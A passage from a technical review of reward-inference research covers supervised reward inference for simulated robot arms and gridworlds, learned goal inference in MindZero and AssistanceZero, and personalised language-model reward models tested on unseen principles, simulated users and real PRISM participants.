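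A study could combine the two approaches by having participants give feedback first on several assigned reward functions, then on a task where they have preferences of their own. The researcher would infer each person's reward function once with the fitted β and once with β = 1, and calculate the best plan under each. Participants would try both plans without knowing which was which and say which they preferred. If people truly preferred the plan based on the fitted β 65% of the time, about 85 participants making one choice each would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

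Such a study could not measure regret, and the final choice would itself be feedback that depends on how the question is worded. It would also give no information about anyone whose two plans were the same. Still, it would directly test whether calibration on artificial goals helps with real ones, which adding more assigned reward functions cannot do.

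## Learning to infer rewards from hundreds of known tasks

A researcher can fit β with only a few known reward functions, because the noisy-choice model already specifies the form of people's errors. With hundreds of known reward functions, the researcher can drop that model and train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues call this *supervised reward inference*. They first posted the method in February 2025 and published a revised version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in August 2026.

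They want to cover behaviour that indicates a goal without achieving it. For example, someone might point at a shelf because they want a box moved there. Pointing does not move the box, so it is hard to explain with a model in which people act to earn reward.

### Training on behaviour paired with rewards

Each training task has a known reward function. The network receives recordings of a demonstrator's behaviour on that task, along with a sample of states, each labelled with its reward. In the robot experiments, a state describes where the robot's hand and the object are.

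The labelled states need not come from the demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues collected them by having a simulated robot arm reach for random places while opening and closing its gripper. The states therefore contain no clue to the goal, which the network has to work out from the demonstrations.

The network has two parts. The first turns each recording into a list of 100 numbers, then combines these lists into a single list of 256 numbers that represents the task. The second takes the task's list and a state, and outputs a reward for that state. Both parts train together to minimise

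loss = average of (predicted reward − true reward)² over the labelled states of all the training tasks

On a new task, the network receives only the behaviour, from which it can predict a reward for any state. An agent then learns by trial and error to maximise those predictions. Sumers and colleagues' network, by contrast, could output only nine fixed values.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

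Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows without limit, acting on the predicted rewards becomes as good as acting on the exact Bayesian answer, even if the number of labelled states per task stays fixed.

The proof relies on two facts. First, the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average. If a certain gesture means that a state is worth 3 points with probability 0.8 and −3 points with probability 0.2, the best prediction is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. Second, an agent unsure of the reward function maximises its expected total reward by planning with the average of the possible reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues computed the same kind of average from a list of candidate reward functions and an explicit model of the human, whereas the network learns it from examples.

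The theorem also assumes that the network is large enough to represent this average, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the labelled states cover everywhere the agent might go. Coverage matters because the proof bounds the loss by the largest error in any state:

reward lost by acting on the predictions ≤ 2 × largest error ÷ (1 − γ)

With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the robot experiments, the agent could lose up to 20 times the largest error in predicted reward. A small average error does not rule out a large loss, because an agent that maximises predicted reward will seek out states where the prediction is too high.

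The most important condition for use with people is that goals and behaviour at test time come from the same distribution as in training. Suppose that 90% of the training goals are on the left of a table, and that demonstrators point to the wrong side 20% of the time. When a new user points right, a perfectly trained network gives the right side a probability of only

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

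If this user wants things on the right as often as on the left, the correct probability is 0.8. With an explicit human model, the researcher could keep the 20% error rate and change only the starting beliefs about goals. The network has learned both together, so a change in what people want can make its inferences wrong even if their error rate stays the same.

### Robot goals from flawed demonstrations

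Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the reaching task, the robot moves its hand to a goal position. In the pick-and-place task, it has to pick up an object and carry it there. Unless stated otherwise, the network trained on 1,280 tasks with randomly placed goals and 10,000 labelled states each. Programs produced all the demonstrations, which were flawed in various ways:

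- In *gestures*, the hand starts at a random position and reaches towards the goal for a short time.
- In *noisy* demonstrations, the hand reaches for the goal but at each step may head for a random place instead.
- In *offset* demonstrations, the hand always reaches for the wrong place, which can be as far off as the point opposite the goal.
- In *hard* demonstrations, the hand draws a circle around the point opposite the goal.

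The score is the fraction of the starting distance to the goal that the robot has closed, averaged over the whole attempt. A robot that never moves scores 0, and even a perfect one scores less than 1 because it takes time to reach the goal.

On the pick-and-place task, an agent that learned from the true rewards scored 0.903, while one that learned from rewards inferred from gestures alone scored 0.822, with a standard error of 0.051. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The scores average 30 trials, each with freshly sampled data, so the standard errors are not affected by overlapping folds.

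Three imitation methods scored about zero, but this is a weak comparison. The gestures never move the object, so a robot that copies them will not move it either. The methods also had no access to the 1,280 known tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues include them to show what happens to methods that assume good demonstrations. The score with the true rewards is a more useful benchmark.

The offset demonstrations show most clearly what the network can learn. Agents trained on its inferred rewards stayed close to optimal however large the offset was, because someone who always reaches for the point opposite the goal still reveals exactly where the goal is. No positive β describes this behaviour. But if a new user reached straight for the goal, a network trained on opposite-point demonstrations would presumably infer that the goal was on the opposite side.

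A researcher who suspected a fixed offset could also add it to an explicit human model as one extra parameter and estimate it from a few known tasks. The network's advantage is that nobody has to anticipate the error.

### When the predicted rewards led the robot astray

Two of the theorem's assumptions failed in practice. When the labelled states left out regions that the agent later explored, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the agent settled there instead of at the goal.

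The network was also too small to represent the pick-and-place rewards exactly. These include a large bonus for success and much smaller rewards for approaching and grasping the object. Fitting the bonus reduced the squared error most, so the network did that and fit the smaller rewards poorly. The agent then often failed to grasp the object and never came close to earning the bonus. Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the problem by gradually increasing the share of training states in which a program was moving the object.

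Prediction error on held-out states might not reveal either failure. To find them, a researcher has to train an agent on the inferred rewards and score it with the true ones.

### How many known tasks the network needs

Schwarzer and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and labelled states, using the hard demonstrations with ten recordings per task. The table shows scores on new goals. An agent trained on the true rewards scored 0.957 for reaching and 0.903 for pick-and-place.

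| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.018 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.792 | 0.269 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.812 | 0.502 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.780 | 0.221 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.768 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.893 | 0.708 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.860 | 0.614 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.784 |

For reaching, more tasks helped more than more labels. With 1,280 tasks and 100 labels each, the network had 128,000 labels and the agent scored 0.860. With 80 tasks and 10,000 labels each, the network had 800,000 labels, but the agent scored only 0.812. Each extra task gives the network another example of how a goal leads to behaviour, while extra labels for a task describe the same goal in more detail.

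The same comparison is inconclusive for pick-and-place (0.614 against 0.502), where the scores have standard errors of up to 0.085. The score for 320 tasks also fell slightly when the number of labels rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network and report that scores rose steadily with more data when they used larger networks.

The number of tasks needed also depends on how much the researcher already knows about the reward function. In another version of the method, the network predicts only the three coordinates of the goal, and a scripted controller uses them to carry out the task. With 80 training tasks, this version scored 0.927 for reaching and 0.764 for pick-and-place. The gain is large, although the scripted controller makes the scores not quite comparable. This version also requires the researcher to know beforehand that every reward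 function amounts to a position in space.

Fitting β on four reward functions relies on even stronger assumptions and uses even less data. Ghosal and colleagues could estimate one number from 20 pieces of feedback because they had already specified which colours matter, the planning method and the form of the errors. If those assumptions are roughly right, four reward functions may be enough. If people make errors that the noisy-choice model cannot represent, adding reward functions will not correct the model, whereas the network can keep improving with more of them.

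Collecting enough data from one person would be difficult. At four seconds per demonstration, as in the seven-person study, 80 tasks with ten demonstrations each would take 53 minutes, and 1,280 tasks would take about 14 hours. These figures exclude the time needed to learn each new goal. If the experimenters assigned the reward functions, a program can calculate the reward labels, so the main constraint is people's time. Researchers could pool demonstrations from many people, but they would then have to hold out people as well as goals.

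The new goals in these experiments were also close to the training goals, since all of them lay in a space of about 60 by 30 by 25 centimetres. With 1,280 random training goals, a new goal is typically about two centimetres from the nearest one, and with 80 it is about five. The tests therefore measure interpolation within one family of reward functions. They do not show what the network would infer from someone who wanted the robot to avoid part of the table or visit two places in order.

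### The 2019 gridworld benchmark again

Schwarzer and colleagues also reran the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, whose network first learned how a demonstrator plans and then searched for rewards that explained the behaviour. The new network took the demonstrator's move probabilities for every square and output rewards for all squares at once. It was given the same number of tasks with known rewards, 7,000, of which 2,000 were used to choose which version of the network to keep. It scored close to the maximum on 1,000 other tasks.

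The main weakness of the original method was that its network only approximated planning. The direct method avoids this because its network does not have to simulate planning.

Part of the direct method's gain may come from learning how rewards are usually arranged. Each grid has seven squares with non-zero rewards, and a network trained on thousands of such grids can learn this pattern, which the original method did not. If this explains part of the gain, the direct method would lose some of its advantage on grids with a different pattern of rewards, even with the same demonstrators.

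The rerun also left out the exact planner, which had done best on the noiseless demonstrators in 2019. It compared the new network only with methods that plan using a neural network. The benchmark still supplies complete policies from simulated demonstrators, which is far more behaviour than a person could provide.

### Learned inference with people

Other researchers train networks to infer goals without any known reward functions, but they need a human model to do it. Baur and colleagues keep an explicit formula for each kind of feedback and train a network to find rewards that make the feedback probable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model to list a person's possible goals with a probability for each. The model's training score is

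sum over the listed goals of q × [log(P(actions | goal) × P(goal)) − log q]

where q is the probability that the model gives to a goal. A planning program or another language model estimates P(actions | goal), the probability that someone with that goal would act as observed. Suppose there are two possible goals, and P(actions | goal) × P(goal) is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other. The model scores −1.20 if it is certain of the first goal and −0.92 if it gives the goals probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which is what Bayes' rule gives.

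This training teaches the model to imitate Bayesian inference quickly, using the assumptions about human behaviour built into the planner. If those assumptions are wrong about the mistakes people make, the trained model will be too. Zhang and colleagues report that the model helped people effectively in real time in a study with human users. Effective help is some evidence that the model inferred their goals, but it does not measure how accurate the inference was.

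*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel to supervised reward inference. Its assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft, but only the builder can see the goal. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A network observes both players' actions and predicts which type of block belongs at each location, and it trains on houses for which the correct blocks are known. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions.

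They could not collect enough human play to train the assistant directly, so they built a simulated builder. They recorded 18 sessions by five people, trained a program to imitate them, and combined it with a planner. When people built alone, this simulated builder gave the moves they made a typical probability of about 14%. A second builder, trained to approximate noisy choice, gave those moves a probability of about one in 200,000. Assistants trained with purely reward-maximising builders like the second one performed worst.

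Sixteen people then each built a different house from a held-out set. After a practice round, each person built their house alone, with the assistant, with a second assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the first assistant than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the second assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

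Each participant had a different house, so the study sampled 16 goals as well as 16 people. This is better evidence about new goals than five reward functions can provide. But the number of blocks saved measures inference only indirectly, because an assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house. The published results do not show how accurately the network predicted the participants' houses.

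The held-out houses also came from the same collection as the training houses. To test the assistant on a different family of goals, researchers could train it on houses, then ask people to build bridges, and score both its block-by-block predictions and the help it gave.

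## Language-model reward models tested on unseen preferences and unseen people

Developers of language models infer rewards from far more feedback than the gridworld and robot studies used. They collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, or use *best-of-N* selection, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The usual human model is the noisy-choice formula with the scores as rewards and β set to 1.

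Most reward models give an answer the same score whoever the user is. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this causes when people disagree. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, always choosing the majority's answer leaves 49% of users dissatisfied. A reward model that adapts to its user could avoid this, but only if it works for preferences and people absent from its training data.

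### New prompts under one shared standard

Researchers who test whether reward models generalise often mean something narrower than generalisation to held-out reward functions. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines generalisation as accuracy in ranking answers on preference data unseen in training, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) focuses on unseen prompts.

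*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. The researchers checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. In five of the six domains, which include factuality, mathematics and safety, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model they tested averaged 84.1% across the six domains.

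All the prompts share one standard for a good answer. Malik and colleagues scored correctness because they consider people's preferences too subjective to target, and they were cautious about safety questions that users might disagree on. This is like testing on new gridworlds where each colour has the same reward as before.

### Preferences stated in words

For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles for judging answers, such as favouring clear, concise language without jargon. They trained a reward model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The model receives a principle as text, with a prompt and several answers, and outputs its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking.

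On the unseen principles, it ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly. The language model it was built from, Qwen3-8B, managed 71.3%, and GPT-4.1 managed 82.5%.

Language models both wrote and judged the answers in this test. Four models scored how well each answer followed the principle, and a program kept only the rankings on which at least three agreed. Two people then checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues discarded any that either person rejected. GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges, so its own test score partly measures agreement with itself. The training labels came from a similar process without the human check, so the trained model may also have learned some of the judges' scoring tendencies.

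A reward model can also do fairly well on this test without being given the principle. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy was still 67.4%, presumably because an answer that is good under one principle is often good under others. The principles therefore account for less than half of the 32 percentage points by which the full model's accuracy exceeded chance.

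*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this problem. Each of its 1,097 instances has four answers to the same request, written in styles that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. For example, a terse and highly formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long and casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each answer is right for exactly one of the four prompts. A reward model that always ranked the answers in the same order, whatever the prompt, would pick the right answer 25% of the time and rank the right answer above a wrong one in 50% of pairs.

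The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, and the best score on pairs was 69.97%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which led on pairs, picked the right answer 49.16% of the time, despite scoring 78.4% on RewardBench 2. The two scores are only roughly comparable because wrong answers in RewardBench 2 contain real faults, while those in the newer test differ from the right ones mainly in style. Still, a model can do well under a shared standard and adapt poorly when the standard changes. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tests six dimensions of preference separately, also reports that reward models often capture several of them poorly.

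Many of the rankings also depended on how the preference was worded. Zhou and Li expressed each preference in three ways, and the model with the highest best-of-N score ranked the four answers identically for all three only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and people inspected a random 20% of the instances.

Neither of these tests measures reward inference. They are like telling a program that blue is worth 0.8 and red −0.6, then asking it to rank paths. The program has no choices to interpret, so it needs no model of human error. Zhou and Li's prompts leave slightly more to infer, because "for teenagers" implies a style without naming it. But following written preferences well does not help with preferences that people cannot put into words.

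### Inferring a new user's preferences from comparisons

Barreto and colleagues infer preferences from choices. Their reward model scores an answer as a weighted sum:

reward for a person = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

In the coloured grid, the features would be the number of tiles of each colour on a path, and the weights would be the values of the colours. For text, nobody knows the right features in advance, so a neural network learns them from many raters' comparisons, along with each rater's weights. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights.

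For example, suppose the network has learned two features, detail and warmth. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while answer B scores 1 and 2. Someone with weights of 1 and 0 values A at 2 and B at 1, so the noisy-choice formula predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time. Someone with weights of 1 and 1 values A at 2 and B at 3, so the formula predicts that they will choose B 73% of the time.

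To test this, Barreto and colleagues used simulated users with known preferences. They defined 13 features that a program can calculate exactly, such as an answer's length and its number of adverbs. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 8,192 possible users. The reward model did not have access to the 13 features and had to learn its own. The researchers trained it on comparisons by 60 simulated raters and tested it on 500 other users.

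| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy on that user's other choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A reward model that used the same scores for every user reached 62.6%. A new user would therefore have been better off with this shared model until they had made somewhere between five and ten comparisons.

The features had to be learned from data that distinguished between raters. When Barreto and colleagues fitted new users' weights to features from the shared model, ten comparisons brought almost no improvement. They also put ten of a user's comparisons into the prompts of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the models' predictions were no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about current language models, which are far stronger.

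Most of the test users had new reward functions. At the rates of liking and disliking in this experiment, fewer than 5% of them should share all 13 preferences with a training rater. But about 18 of the 60 raters would dislike any given feature and the rest would like it, so the experiment tests new combinations of preferences seen in training, as does the shapes game of Sumers and colleagues.

Barreto and colleagues knew the true rewards, so they could also test what happens when a program acts on its estimate of them. They had the adapted model and the shared model each pick the best of up to 40 answers, then compared the two picks under the user's true reward function. The adapted model's pick had the higher true reward more often, and its lead grew with the number of answers. This tests behaviour and not just predictions, although it compares two methods rather than measuring regret.

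The simulated users always chose the answer with the higher true reward, so the experiment tests whether a program can find someone's weights from error-free choices. It does not test whether the noisy-choice formula describes how people err.

### Many raters or many comparisons

Barreto and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. For a large number of raters, the limit is roughly proportional to the square root of

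[variation between raters + (variation within a rater ÷ comparisons per rater)] ÷ number of raters

More comparisons from the same raters reduce only the second term in the brackets, so with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many comparisons each makes.

Suppose the two kinds of variation both equal 1 and a researcher can collect 350 comparisons. With seven raters making 50 comparisons each, the expression is 0.146. With 350 raters making one each, it is 0.0057, and the limit is about five times lower. For the same reason, the 35 trials in the seven-person study count for fewer than 35 independent ones. Collecting one comparison per rater would not by itself allow personalisation, because a program still needs several comparisons from each user to fit that user's weights.

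### Leaving out one reward model at a time

In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues came close to the leave-one-reward-out design, using eight publicly available reward models as stand-ins for users. In each fold, seven supplied the training comparisons and the eighth was the new user, whose weights the program inferred from 50 comparisons. They repeated the experiment with ten reward models on a second dataset. The adapted model matched or significantly beat the unadapted one in most folds, but they plot the accuracies without listing them.

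The stand-ins agreed so often that Barreto and colleagues kept only the examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. This makes the shared model look worse than it would in ordinary use. There were eight stand-ins, so the remaining examples split them five to three or four to four. On a five-to-three split, a shared model that predicts the majority view of the seven training stand-ins will be right in the five folds that hold out a member of the majority and wrong in the other three. On a four-to-four split, removing any stand-in leaves a majority of four to three on the opposite side, so the model will be wrong in all eight folds. The filter makes it easier to see whether a method can adapt, but it exaggerates how much users would gain from adaptation.

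These reward models were trained on human preferences, so each reflects an average over many people. Barreto and colleagues expect the benefit to be larger for individuals, whose preferences should vary more. But individuals are also less consistent than a reward model, which would make their preferences harder to infer.

### New people with familiar preferences

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a mixture of a few typical users, or *prototypes*. The program learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons. For a new person, it has to infer only the weight on each prototype, and the weights sum to one.

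The method predicted 91.6% of new users' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, given ten comparisons from each user. It was slightly more accurate for users in the training data, at 92.8%. An earlier personalised method reached 55.3% for new users.

These "users" followed a rule, because the dataset was modified so that the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority always prefers the shorter one. Both preferences were in the training data, so the new users did not have new reward functions. Ten comparisons are more than enough to tell which of the two groups someone belongs to. The earlier method was also at a disadvantage because it treats all new users alike, so it did not use their ten comparisons.

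Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot represent someone whose preferences are not a mixture of the prototypes. If one prototype is a person who likes long summaries and the other is a person who likes short ones, no mixture of them describes someone who ignores length and cares about accuracy. Similarly, Barreto and colleagues' model cannot represent a preference that depends on a feature it never learned. Both limits are equivalent to leaving the true reward function off the list of candidates.

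### Results with real raters

Personalisation has helped much less with real people. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two datasets of human choices. One is PRISM, in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. The other contains the original human judgements of Reddit summaries, without the length rule. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate answers.

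Cai and colleagues held out half of the people, then fitted each method to some of the held-out people's choices and tested it on their remaining choices. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the people. Their method, MRM, learns starting weights that need only a small adjustment for each new user. The table shows accuracy for the held-out people.

| Method | PRISM (1,287 people) | Reddit summaries (40 people) |
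|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe, which closely resembles Barreto and colleagues' model | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| MRM with a newer underlying model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

PAL did worse than no personalisation on both datasets. MRM did better, but by only 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on the summaries when it used the older underlying model. People in PRISM may have tastes too similar for personalisation to matter much, or they may have given too little feedback to reveal their differences. Too little feedback probably explains part of the result, since LoRe did worse than the shared model on PRISM but better on the summaries, where each new person supplied 50 comparisons.

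The shortage of feedback also makes it hard to tell whom a method fails. Cai and colleagues report that MRM predicted only 37.9% of choices for the lowest-scoring tenth of new PRISM users, which is below chance. But *EXACT* (2026) reports only about 19.5 comparisons per person in PRISM. If about ten of these were used for testing, and the method's true accuracy were 65% for everyone, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% through bad luck. The low score is therefore little evidence that these people have unusual preferences.

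### Asking the same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people liked the results. Two years after the first study, the researchers re-recruited 530 of the PRISM participants and had each talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was a standard language model. The second was trained further on the combined preferences of all PRISM participants, and the third was trained similarly but also learned a representation of each individual. The fourth was a standard model whose prompt included the person's demographic details and, in some cases, a summary of their earlier feedback.

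| Chatbot | Share of trials in which people preferred its first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% |
| Standard model | 22.0% |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% |

Training on human preferences clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from the pooled data. The difference between individual and pooled training was borderline significant (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After longer conversations, people rated the individually trained chatbot 1.5 points higher out of 100. Changing preferences are unlikely to explain why the difference was so small, since 92% of people agreed that the description of their preferences from two years earlier still fitted.

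Personalising with a written description of the person did worse than not personalising at all. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to shorter replies, because people tended to choose longer ones. The comparison therefore does not settle whether stated or inferred preferences are the better guide. The participants had also supplied the original training data, so the study tests generalisation to new conversations but not to new people.

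Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using their profile. When it read a participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots, its favourite matched the person's 40.1% of the time. When it held its own conversations, its favourite matched 32.3% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

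The simulated users' rankings, averaged over everyone, were close to the human rankings. But when GPT-4o judged the human conversations, it ranked pooled training above individual training, reversing the human result on the comparison that matters most for personalisation. Simulated users of this kind may be adequate for choosing between very different chatbots, but they are poor evidence that a method has inferred what a particular person wants.

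### No known reward for real users

The language-model studies are much larger than the gridworld ones. Ghosal and colleagues had 350 pieces of feedback from seven people, while Cai and colleagues used choices by more than a thousand people. The larger studies can also test a reward model on people whose data was not used to train it.

No one knows the true reward functions of the people in PRISM, so researchers can only check whether a method predicts their choices, and those choices contain errors. The ratings and rankings that Kirk and colleagues collected in the same trial agree on roughly 79% of pairs, which is what we would expect if each measure independently matched a person's settled preference 88% of the time. A reward model that represented everyone's preferences perfectly would then predict only 88% of their choices.

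Prediction accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model is. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark tracked performance in best-of-N selection well, but a high-scoring reward model could give much worse results in training if it came from a different model family from the model being trained. Tests designed around individual users may predict usefulness better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs an answer that follows a user's own rubric with one that violates it, and reports that its scores track performance in both selection and training more closely than those of existing benchmarks.

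Unlike the people in PRISM, the simulated users of Barreto and colleagues have known rewards, but they don't make human errors. The seven-person study had both known rewards and human errors. Researchers could get both for text by assigning people some of the preferences that Barreto and colleagues gave their simulated users, such as favouring short answers with few adverbs. A program could calculate each answer's true score, and people would make real mistakes because few would count every adverb. The researchers could then fit a human model on several of these preferences and test whether it helps to infer one they had left out.
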